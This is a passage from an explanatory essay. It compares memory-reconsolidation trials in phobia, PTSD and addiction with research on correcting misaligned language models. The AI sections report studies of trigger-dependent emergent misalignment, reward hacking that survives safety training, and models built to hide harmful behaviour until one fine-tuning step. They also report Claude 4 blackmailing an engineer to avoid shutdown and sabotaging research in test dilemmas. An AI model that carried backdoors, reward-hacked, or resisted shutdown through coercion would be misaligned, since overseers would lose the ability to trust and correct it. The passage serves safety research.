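A trial without a drug was more encouraging. *Use of a Brief Fear Memory Reactivation Procedure for Enhancing Exposure Therapy* (2017) gave people with a fear of spiders or snakes the same short reminder either before or after exposure therapy. A month later, those who had the reminder first were less afraid, but they had also unexpectedly lost their fear faster during the exposure. Reconsolidation is supposed to reduce the later return of fear, so the faster progress suggests the reminder may simply have made the exposure work better.

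### Meeting the spider again

In the largest of the placebo-controlled spider trials, Peters, Filmer and colleagues tested whether a single session is enough (*Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial*, 2025). They treated 69 people with spider phobia. Each person stood with their hands on a glass box in front of an open terrarium while a researcher sprayed the tarantula with water to make it move. This usually took two to four minutes, and the participant took a pill within five minutes of finishing.

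Two groups, one on propranolol and one on placebo, returned two days later and approached a tarantula and a house spider as closely as they could. A third group took propranolol but returned for this test only after four weeks. Peters and colleagues followed all three groups for a year.

The drug had no clear advantage at the first test, whether that came after two days or four weeks. But over the year, the people who had taken propranolol and met the spiders after two days approached the tarantula more closely than either of the other groups. Those who had taken propranolol and waited four weeks did no better than the placebo group.

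This fits poorly with the claim that one session rewrites the memory. If the drug had weakened the stored fear on the day of treatment, the fear should still have been weak four weeks later. The results after the late meeting look more like those of a treatment that had worn off or never worked.

Peters and colleagues suggest that the drug weakens the emotional part of the memory, but that people stop thinking of themselves as phobic only if they soon find out that they can approach a spider. This could explain why their fear ratings depended on an early encounter with one. It explains their behaviour less well, because people with a weakened fear should have come closer to the tarantula when they next saw it, even if that was four weeks later.

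Alternatively, meeting the spiders may itself have worked as exposure therapy. The placebo group also became much less afraid after meeting the spiders at two days. From four to twelve weeks after treatment, they reported less fear than the people who had taken propranolol and met the spiders late. The timing of the meeting may therefore have mattered more than the drug, although these two groups differed in both. A fourth group, with a placebo and a late meeting, would have helped to separate the effect of the timing from that of the drug.

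Exposure doesn't explain everything, because the drug and placebo groups had the same early meeting, yet the drug group did better over the following year. The placebo group kept its early gains but did not improve further. Propranolol leaves the body within about a day, so if the advantage is real, the treatment must have caused a change that outlasted the drug and made the meeting more useful.

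But the evidence for that advantage is fragile. Only 51 people took the final tarantula test. The drug's benefit on the fear questionnaire appeared among those who stayed for the full year but not in the whole sample. Heart rate and blood pressure fell just as much on placebo, so the researchers could not confirm that the drug had taken effect.

The trial also shows that testing a patient can be part of the treatment, whereas asking a corrected model questions does not change it.

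### Post-traumatic stress

In post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), memories of a terrifying event intrude on daily life and patients avoid whatever reminds them of it. Treanor (2017) reviewed early attempts to use reconsolidation in treatment. Wood and colleagues reported one of the failures in 2015. They gave veterans propranolol with or without a reminder of the trauma and found no significant difference in symptoms.

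A year later, Brunet, Saumier and colleagues reported a clear success (*Reduction of PTSD Symptoms With Pre-Reactivation Propranolol Therapy*, 2018). Roullet, Vaiva and colleagues then tried to repeat it at three French hospitals (*Traumatic memory reactivation with or without propranolol for PTSD and comorbid MD*, 2021).

The two trials used nearly the same procedure. Once a week for six weeks, patients took propranolol or a placebo and waited about 90 minutes. In the first session, they wrote a one-page account of the event in the present tense, including details such as how their bodies had felt. In later sessions, they read the account to the therapist. Psychiatric News' *Propranolol May Help Patients With PTSD* (2018) reports that Brunet's patients read it "as if they were back in the event".

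Both trials used the PCL-S, a questionnaire on which patients rate their symptoms. Scores run from 17 to 85, and a score of 45 or more warrants clinical attention.

| | Brunet and colleagues | Roullet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 60 adults, ill for at least six months | 66 adults, ill for at least three months |
| Patients who completed treatment | 30 | 58 |
| Fall in PCL-S score on placebo | 5 points | 18.9 points |
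| Fall in PCL-S score on propranolol | About 15 points more than on placebo | 17.1 points |
| Last follow-up | Six months: 38.4 on propranolol, 69.0 on placebo | Three months: 45.2 on propranolol, 41.5 on placebo |

Patients on propranolol improved by similar amounts in the two trials, roughly 20 and 17 points. The trials' results differ because the placebo patients in France improved almost four times as much as those in Canada. By the end of treatment, about 61% of the French patients on propranolol and 66% of those on placebo no longer met the criteria for PTSD.

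Roullet and colleagues think that repeatedly recalling the trauma worked as exposure, even though each session took only three to ten minutes. They also point to the safe setting and sympathetic staff. These factors explain why their placebo patients did well, but not why Brunet's did badly after much the same procedure.

Part of the answer may be how each trial measured symptoms. Brunet and colleagues also had clinicians interview the patients, and the placebo group improved by 1.25 standard deviations on the interview, compared with only 0.55 on the questionnaire. The propranolol group improved by 1.76 on the interview, so the drug still did better than placebo, but by much less than on the questionnaire.

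The French trial is better evidence on whether propranolol helps, mainly because 88% of its patients finished treatment. Only half did in the Canadian trial, so its final comparison depends heavily on how the analysis handled the missing patients. The same caution applies to the Canadian trial's large six-month result.

Roullet and colleagues found a hint of a lasting benefit. Among patients who began with severe symptoms, scores kept falling in the three months after treatment for those who had received propranolol and rose for those who had received placebo. This pattern would be expected if the drug had rewritten the memory and exposure had only overlaid it. But the comparison was exploratory, the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly.

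Even a clear benefit would not have shown that the drug blocked reconsolidation. Propranolol takes over an hour to reach its peak in the blood, so both teams gave it before the reminder. The drug may therefore have affected the recall itself, as in the first volunteer experiment. Neither trial had a group that took the drug without recalling the trauma, so neither could show that the reminder was necessary.

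More recent work has not settled the question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol in the prevention and treatment*, pooled seven studies with 251 people and found that propranolol reduced the risk of a bad outcome by about a third. However, four of the studies gave the drug soon after a trauma to prevent PTSD, so they bear on whether propranolol stops a new memory from forming rather than whether it changes an existing one. One of the three treatment studies compared the drug with an antidepressant instead of a placebo.

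Li and colleagues also describe the French follow-up as if all the patients on propranolol had kept improving while those on placebo got worse, which was true only of the severe cases. Their result is therefore weak evidence that propranolol treats established PTSD and almost no evidence about reconsolidation.

*Mapping memory at scale* (Sierra, Ortega-Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of the PTSD trials as mixed. It proposes that this is because the brain stores a fear across many connected regions, so when a treatment disrupts one, the others can compensate. The evidence for this comes mostly from rodents, and the argument applies better to a drug infused into one region than to a pill, which reaches the whole brain.

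A trial of the treatment in children with PTSD is recruiting and should finish in September 2027, according to DataLookout's *Treatment of Pediatric Post-traumatic Stress Disorder With Memory Reactivation*.

### Addiction

Cues can trigger craving much as they trigger fear, so researchers have also tried retrieval-extinction on addiction. In 2012, Xue and colleagues reported that it reduced craving in people who had stopped using heroin, and that the effect lasted at least six months.

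Germeroth and colleagues tested it on smokers who wanted to quit, in a randomised trial published in 2017. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the 87 smokers had not smoked for three days. In each of two sessions, they watched a five-minute video, waited ten minutes and then spent an hour looking at smoking-related pictures without being able to smoke. One group's video showed smoking, which served as the reminder, and the other group's video was neutral.

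The smokers who had the reminder lost more of their craving. Boggs reports in *Memory-updating intervention enhances smoking cessation* that they also smoked less, and Merlo, Belluscio and colleagues (2024) report in *Memory persistence* that both effects lasted a month or more.

This trial is a good test of whether the reminder helps, because both groups had the same two hours of extinction. The reminder added only ten minutes of smoking cues, so the extra exposure is unlikely to explain the benefit. But the trial did not vary the gap between the reminder and extinction, so it could not show that the benefit depended on a limited period in which the memory can change.

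*A virtual reality study on postretrieval extinction of smoking memory reconsolidation* varied the gap between retrieval and extinction. Extinction reduced craving when it came 15 minutes after a virtual smoking scene, but not when it came immediately after the scene or without one. This agrees with the original experiments in rats. However, the study measured craving only two days after the start, so it provides little evidence about whether the change lasts.

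Other researchers have used methods related to those in Germeroth's trial, but have not repeated it exactly. *A novel stress-based intervention reduces cigarette use in non-treatment seeking smokers* (Barnabe, Gamache and colleagues, 2022) tested whether stress would strengthen retrieval-extinction in 76 people. Syfrah, a website that tracks clinical trials, lists as completed a larger trial of retrieval-extinction in smokers, with a target of 191 participants.

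Drug treatments for addiction have a mixed record too. Merlo and colleagues report that ketamine given after a reminder of alcohol reduced heavy drinking for up to nine months, and that the effect was larger when the reminder included a surprise. Memantine, which blocks the same type of receptor as ketamine, did not reduce smoking.

Smoking also offers a natural relearning test that fear trials lack, because a smoker who lapses pairs the old cues with nicotine again. If retrieval-extinction rewrites the memory, smokers who had it should return to their habit more slowly after a first cigarette than smokers who had ordinary extinction. That slower return would be evidence of rewriting that a difference in average craving cannot provide.

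### The coherence therapy procedure

Therapists who use coherence therapy try to change an emotional learning without drugs. In their view, a symptom persists because the patient has learned, often without being able to put it into words, that the symptom is needed to avoid something worse. The therapist first helps the patient find and state that learning, then looks for something else the patient knows or has experienced that contradicts it.

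Ecker, Ticic and Hulley describe the next steps in their 2012 book *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*:

1. The patient recalls the old learning vividly enough to feel that it is true.
2. While it is still active, the patient experiences something that also feels true and cannot be reconciled with it.
3. The therapist repeats the pairing several times, during the session and often afterwards with a written card that the patient reads each day.

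One of their cases concerns a man who doubted himself in work meetings, although he did his job well. He discovered that he expected people to hate him if he sounded confident, because he had hated his father's overbearing manner. He later kept quiet about an idea in a meeting, then saw a colleague propose it confidently and the others welcome it. The therapist had him hold this scene and his old expectation in mind together, and his self-doubt faded.

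Ecker and his colleagues think that the contradiction makes the old learning changeable and that the repetitions then rewrite it. This method is stricter than the one in the PTSD trials, where patients recalled the trauma but the procedure did not include a particular experience that contradicted what they had learned from it.

### A claim about all therapies

In *Memory reconsolidation, emotional arousal, and the process of change in psychotherapy* (2015), Lane, Ryan, Nadel and Greenberg proposed more broadly that behavioural, cognitive, emotion-focused and psychodynamic therapies all work by updating old emotional memories. In their account, therapy reactivates an old memory and adds a new emotional experience that becomes part of it, and the patient then practises new ways of behaving in many situations.

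Ecker and his colleagues agreed that reconsolidation matters in therapy but objected to the emphasis on emotional arousal. In their view, the essential step is a mismatch between what the patient has learned to expect and what the patient experiences.

The broad version of the claim could explain why very different therapies often help to a similar degree, but it is hard to test against the hypothesis that patients learn something new that competes with the old memory. Exposure therapy also activates a fear, contradicts it and has patients practise in different places, yet most researchers attribute its benefits to new learning.

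The symptom scores from the French PTSD trial fit two explanations of recovery equally well. Placebo patients relived a trauma in the company of kind staff, and most of them recovered. Lane and colleagues could say that the kindness became part of the old memory, while others could say that the patients learned through exposure that remembering was safe.

### What the case reports can show

Case reports can describe a procedure and show that some patients improve dramatically after it. They cannot identify the mechanism, because symptoms can also fade through exposure, expectation, a trusting relationship with the therapist or the passing of time. Therapists are also more likely to write up their successes. Elsey and Kindt's 43 patients were treated more uniformly and assessed more carefully than those in most published cases, but a placebo turned out to work about as well.

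Proponents answer that in their cases the symptom stops, the old triggers no longer provoke the emotion, and the patient can maintain the change without effort. Ecker argues that competing learning could not produce all three, because the old response would still be there and the patient would have to keep resisting it. He and his colleagues also say they worked out their steps in the clinic before they knew of the research on reconsolidation, and that they later found the same steps in successful cases from other therapies.

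The pattern is a reasonable clue, but it is less distinctive than Ecker suggests. New safety learning does not always take effort to maintain. A rat after extinction presumably isn't making an effort to stay calm, yet its fear can return in another chamber. The agreement with laboratory research would also be stronger evidence if the key human experiments had replicated better. Finding the same steps in successful cases means little unless they are rarer in unsuccessful ones.

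Ecker also argues that the reminders in the failed experiments may not have contradicted what the person had learned. That could be true, and coherence therapy is better suited than a standard laboratory procedure to finding a contradiction that fits the individual. But to test this, therapists would have to judge whether the contradiction was strong enough before they knew whether the patient had recovered.

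A randomised trial could test the central claim directly. Every patient would recall the same kind of emotional learning and have the same contradicting experience, for the same total time. One group would do both together, and the other would do them on separate days. Independent assessors would then follow the patients for at least a year and record how they responded to their old triggers. If the first group relapsed less often, even though it had improved no more at first, that would support Ecker's sequence far better than reports of successful cases, however many there were.

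## Behavioural tests of corrected models

Researchers who correct a language model usually know what taught it to misbehave, while therapists rarely know what caused a patient's fear. Researchers can also try to bring the misbehaviour back without harming anyone, most simply by changing the prompt.

Correction looks easy when models are tested on ordinary prompts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the full paper on OpenAI's quick repair of GPT-4o, reports that 200 benign examples completely suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. The benign examples did not have to cover the same subject as the bad ones. The test consisted of 44 questions on topics such as health, making money quickly and what the model would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted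 something illegal or unethical. The questions didn't look like coding tasks, so the result doesn't show how the repaired model behaves when a prompt resembles the insecure-code data.

### Good data mixed with bad

Dubiński and colleagues tested that with eight standard questions from Betley and colleagues, collecting 100 answers to each. They asked the questions both plainly and with the coding prompt described earlier, which tells the model to answer as a Python string.

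In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o and a later model, GPT-4.1, on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, both models looked aligned on the plain questions, but under the coding prompt, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the plain questions less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. Under the coding prompt, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. The misbehaviour was as broad as in the original experiments.

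The cue can also be a topic. In another mixture, made up of recipes, every fish dish contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves, and all the other dishes were safe. After training with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry, and 8.7% were when a user was bored on a fishing trip. In a third mixture, with bad security advice, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers in response to "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner", a request that real users make all the time.

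These results should worry any developer whose training data might contain bad examples. But mixing good and bad examples differs from correcting a model, because the mixture never shows the model a good answer in the setting where it learns the bad ones. Examples that look like coding tasks teach misbehaviour, examples that look like conversations teach good behaviour, and the model learns to tell them apart. The two-weight network would also learn to misbehave whenever the coding cue appeared if its target were always 1 with the cue and 0 without it.

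### Good data after bad

Dubiński and colleagues also tested corrective training that began after the bad training had ended. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful conversations. After 10,000 conversations, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but under the coding prompt 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate for the plain questions.

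The ratio makes the effect look larger than it is. The three training runs gave 2,400 answers in total, 100 per question in each run, so 0.41% is about ten answers, and the rate without the coding prompt is about one. The misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions. The remaining misalignment is probably real, because the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt, and Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 and with another set of good conversations. But it is far below the 25.0% they measured in the model whose training mixture was 90% insecure code.

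The corrective conversations were general requests for help, so according to the learning rule described earlier, they should have had little effect on weights that respond only to coding cues. Any misbehaviour that depended on those weights should have survived. Most of the misbehaviour disappeared, so most of it probably depended on something that is also active in ordinary conversation.

The training may have changed the model's misaligned disposition, or covered it with a new habit general enough to affect responses to coding prompts too. Tests that only vary the prompt cannot tell these possibilities apart, so a relearning test would be needed.

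### A control model that misbehaved

An independent attempt to build such a model from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller open model, appeared in August 2026. Training on insecure code did not make Qwen broadly misaligned, so the experimenter started from a version that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice, and trained it on 10,000 of Dubiński's helpful conversations. Prompts with a medical theme then reduced misbehaviour, when they should have brought it out.

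The control, a clean copy of Qwen trained only on the good conversations, unexpectedly gave some misaligned answers. It did so 5.0% of the time when the system prompt included the line "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", and 2.1% of the time without that line. The original Qwen gave none in either case. Qwen's software had silently added the line to all 10,000 training examples, so the line marked the new data much as the coding format marks insecure code. Two further training runs produced similar gaps.

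The effect is small and partly depends on the scoring. The gap came almost entirely from 18 advice questions that the experimenter had written, and it was close to zero on the eight standard ones. The identity line also made the model less coherent. The main analysis left out incoherent answers, and including them shrinks the gap from 2.9 to 1.7 percentage points. The "good" data may not have been entirely good, since some conversations still contained replies from an older collection in which people had only picked the better of two answers.

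Even so, the result shows that corrective data can itself introduce misbehaviour, so misbehaviour after corrective training need not be a remnant of the old disposition. Dubiński and colleagues compared their repaired GPT-4o with the original model, which had no further training. A stricter comparison would use a copy of the original model trained on the same good conversations but not on the insecure code.

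### Safety training after reward hacking

In a more realistic setting, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that far more misalignment remained after corrective training. They published the study in November 2025, and Dubiński and colleagues summarise it. The models learned to reward-hack, which means getting a high score from the grader without properly doing the task, and became broadly misaligned as a result. The researchers then gave them standard safety training, a form of reinforcement learning based on human preferences, using chat-like prompts.

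Misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task.

That figure is the worst of several results. It is still very different from the 0.41% left in GPT-4o, most likely because agentic tasks are less like the corrective data. The coding prompt only changes the format of a chat question, while an agentic task differs from a chat in its instructions, its length and what the model can do. It may also matter that the models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning instead of by copying a few thousand examples.

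The pattern closely resembles renewal in rats, and it is the best evidence so far that ordinary safety training can produce an overlay. Alternatively, the correction may have rewritten whatever drove misbehaviour in chat but left unchanged a separate tendency that the models had learned for agentic work. In either case, a developer who tested only in chat would have concluded that the model was fixed.

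### Inoculation prompting

Some developers try to prevent the bad behaviour from spreading. In inoculation prompting, they train the model on the bad examples with an added instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so that less of it carries over when the instruction is absent. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

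Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models can still misbehave when the system prompt contains certain words. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model gave misaligned answers under that instruction, but also under harmless ones such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The harmless instructions did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

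In another case, experimenters trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless-looking questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. The model then gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same unusual format as the examples. Inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" largely prevented this in nine of ten training runs. When the experimenters restored the instruction after training, the rate rose to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought out the persona in many answers. With a differently worded inoculation, only close paraphrases of it had any effect, so it is hard to predict which words will become triggers.

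The same tests qualify an earlier finding by Betley and colleagues, who saw no broad misalignment in models trained on examples where users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. When Dubiński and colleagues put the standard questions in a classroom setting, 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, but only 0.3% of GPT-4o's were.

Training that is closer to reinforcement learning leaves less misalignment behind. When GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong trivia answers that it had written itself, the training instruction later brought out misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% without written reasoning in the training examples and 3.1% with it. The rate was 6.3% when the examples contained only empty reasoning markers, so most of the fall occurred even without the reasoning text.

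Anthropic's training uses both the model's own answers and written reasoning, which may help explain its better results. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested their models without the inoculating instruction, so their 75% to 90% figure does not cover the situation in which Dubiński's models did worst.

Inoculation is preventive, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether later correction rewrites a disposition. They do show that training readily ties a behaviour to incidental wording. A correction could also become tied to such wording and work only when it was present.

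### Two models with the same answers

Each of these experiments is a search for a prompt that brings out the misbehaviour. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such search, however thorough, can establish how a model will behave after its next update.

A tiny network shows why. Let it multiply its input by one weight and then by another:

y = w₂ × w₁ × x

With both weights at 1, an input of 1 gives an output of 1. With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1 the output is also 1, and the two networks agree on every other input as well. Now train each of them for one step on an input of 1 with a target of 0.9. The error is 0.1, and each weight falls by learning rate × error × the other weight. With a learning rate of 0.1:

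| | Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | 1 | w₁ = 0.99, w₂ = 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Network B | w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 | 1 | w₁ = 9.999, w₂ = 0 | 0 |

The same small correction barely moves network A and wipes out what network B had learned.

Real networks have large matrices in place of single weights, so there are far more ways to rearrange the weights without changing any output. Bakman and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the weights can be arranged so that a single training step on a given set of data makes the network produce a particular forbidden answer. The data can be harmless and unrelated to that answer. They also prove that the number of forbidden answers a network can hide may grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

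They then built such models from Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model to behave well with its current weights, but badly with the weights it would have after one training step on 32 everyday instructions from Alpaca, a public collection. The table shows how often the models responded safely to 500 harmful requests before and after a single step on different kinds of harmless data.

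| Model | Before | Same 32 Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly, another set of instructions | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Llama, fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral, original | 85.2% | 80.9% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral's answers looked safer than the original's, so anyone using them to choose between the two models would have picked the wrong one. The method also worked for other kinds of misbehaviour. One step cut the fragile Llama's accuracy on trivia questions from 54.9% to 6.2%, and in another experiment it restored private facts the model had appeared to forget.

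Bakman and colleagues made the fragile models deliberately. They do not claim that ordinary training produces anything so extreme, and their method failed when they made the training step ten times smaller. Unlike the networks in the proof, the real models did not match the originals answer for answer, so a longer test might have exposed them. The experiments show that a model can be this fragile, but they do not measure how often corrective training produces such models.

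Passing a test that examines only outputs is evidence only about the model as it stands, on prompts like those in the test. Many models change after release because customers fine-tune them, and a developer who wants to know what will happen then has to update a copy and test it again. One update is not enough, because a developer who updated the copies only on the maths problems would probably have passed both fragile models.

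### Corrections that carry over to new situations

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that corrective training can change behaviour beyond the examples it uses. The paper addresses a fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

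Researchers first generated tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the answers also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

They then trained the model on conversations in which the user faces a dilemma and asks for advice. These are quite unlike the tests, where the model itself is tempted and has tools it can use to act. Yet training on 3 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like data. The model trained on advice also did best in a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour, on which the test-like training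 had brought no improvement.

Released models showed the same contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on test-like dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations very different from those dilemmas it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on cases like the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

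It is less clear why the advice worked. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly lower than before training. The quality of the advice therefore mattered a great deal, and the experiments do not show that training on data unlike the test is an advantage in itself.

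In one variation, the researchers trained the model on highly aligned answers preceded by an instruction to stop at nothing in pursuit of its goals. This instruction makes the model behave worse when used alone, but training with it reduced misalignment more than training without it. That result is consistent with the reconsolidation hypothesis that corrections work better while the bad tendency is active. However, this comparison, like Epifano's, covers only misbehaviour straight after training.

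Other results in the same work look more like overlay. Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that safety training had shaped the Claude character, and that outside that role the model fell back on what it had learned from fiction about AI. They also found that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. The same gap had left MacDiarmid's models misaligned on agentic tasks. Adding tools to the training prompts, even ones irrelevant to the request, made the model improve faster on the dilemmas.

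Broad improvement helps users, but it doesn't show whether the old disposition is gone, because an overlay can also improve behaviour broadly. Claude's fault is also harder to study than a model organism's. If the tendency came from the original training on internet text, there is no earlier copy of the model without it to compare against in a relearning test.

### Does the benefit last through further training?

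Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefit of constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result under different conditions. Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned in settings close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic chat and agentic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI. It is welcome that the harmful effect faded, but this suggests that any benefit from the same kind of training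 would fade too.

Training on documents may need to be combined with training on demonstrations. Another team at Anthropic first taught two open Qwen models a written specification of how they should behave, then trained them on demonstrations of good behaviour. Misalignment in agentic dilemmas fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither kind of training alone came close to reductions this large.

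*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides broader evidence that corrections can generalise. In this study, AI agents devised corrective training for ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for and in audits with long conversations, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These separate tests are more convincing than the scores the agents optimised for, because trying many methods and keeping the highest-scoring ones tends to favour methods that suit the benchmark used for selection. Researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults.

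Researchers selected the methods behind these successes because they generalised, so typical results may be worse. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, an account of the work of Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also expects tests of outputs to become less informative, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so less of the reasoning behind an answer appears in text that testers can read.

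## Measurements inside corrected models

If tests of outputs become less informative, as Lindsey expects, researchers will have to rely more on measurements of a model's internal activity. These may detect a disposition that no test prompt brings out.

### Finding a direction and testing it

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token and passes it to the next layer. In Qwen2.5-14B, each list has 5,120 numbers. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions, where many properties of a text correspond to directions. To find a direction for misalignment, they can average these lists over misaligned answers and over aligned answers, then subtract one average from the other.

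Let h be the list of numbers and u a direction of length 1. The activity along the direction is h·u, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Experimenters can intervene in two ways while the model is running:

remove the direction: h becomes h − (h·u)u

add the direction: h becomes h + αu, where α is the dose

For example, if h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the activity along u is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Removing the direction leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no activity along u. Adding or subtracting a direction is called steering. Neither steering nor removing a direction changes the model's weights.

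If adding a direction makes a well-behaved model misbehave, the direction can cause misbehaviour. If removing it from a misaligned model stops the misbehaviour, that model was relying on it. Both tests need a control with a random direction, because any large disturbance can change a model's answers. Adding a direction may also produce a response that no ordinary input would, as may switching on labelled memory cells in mice.

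Some studies use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction and often a recognisable meaning.

### Toxic components that stayed in place

An early study of this kind found an overlay. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make GPT-2 medium, a small early model, less toxic. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

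Before the training, Lee and colleagues had identified 128 components that push the output towards insults and obscenities. The training left these components almost unchanged. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the activity reaching the toxic components, so that they switched on less often. When the researchers made the weights that switch on seven of these components ten times larger, toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before the training.

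This toxicity came from GPT-2's original training, not from a disposition added later. DPO also discourages large departures from the original model, and Lee and colleagues suspect this is why the changes were so small and widely spread. Supervised corrective training usually has no such restraint, so it might change the model more.

Later work revised the explanation of how DPO works around a model's toxic components. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They set the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity and changed nothing else. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in the same type of layer. Nearly half of these neurons moved towards toxicity, but the others outweighed them. The weights that Yang and colleagues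 compared were still almost identical before and after training, so their result does not change the earlier finding that the toxic components remain.

Other training methods may change a model's internal representations differently. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six ways of training on preferences. DPO often rotated or weakened the representation of which answers people prefer, while two of the other methods made it easier to read and two left it largely unchanged.

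Developers can also train against a model's internal representation of toxicity. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that trains a model until a second network can no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text by the model's internal activity. In GPT-2 small, this cut toxicity on unfamiliar prompts from 0.51 to 0.19 with little loss of fluency. The paper reports that the reduction withstood relearning, which makes it a promising counterexample to the view that training can only add an overlay.

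### Personas behind emergent misalignment

Broad misalignment seems to depend partly on personas, which are characters that a model can already imitate before bad training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared their features with those of models trained on good advice. Features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and requests for an "uncensored" assistant were stronger in the models trained on harmful advice, while features linked to refusals and to being an assistant were weaker.

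The researchers then steered each model with about 30 promising features. About a fifth of the features caused misalignment when added to an aligned model. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after bad training. Features picked at random from those that had shifted most almost never caused misalignment.

Subtracting a single feature could also repair a misaligned Gemma 2 model, reducing misalignment to about 1% whichever kind of bad advice had caused it. However, subtracting the features that were best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably repair it. A feature that can cause misalignment is therefore not always responsible for it in a particular model.

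OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that strengthening some of the features that bad training had weakened also re-aligned models. Corrective training might work the same way, by strengthening the assistant persona until it outweighs the misaligned one, which would make it an overlay, much like ordinary extinction.

Steering along a single direction may not fully correct a misaligned model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Steering it towards honesty made it more honest than the original model on a separate test, but 21% to 24% of its answers were still misaligned.

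### Blocking the persona during bad training

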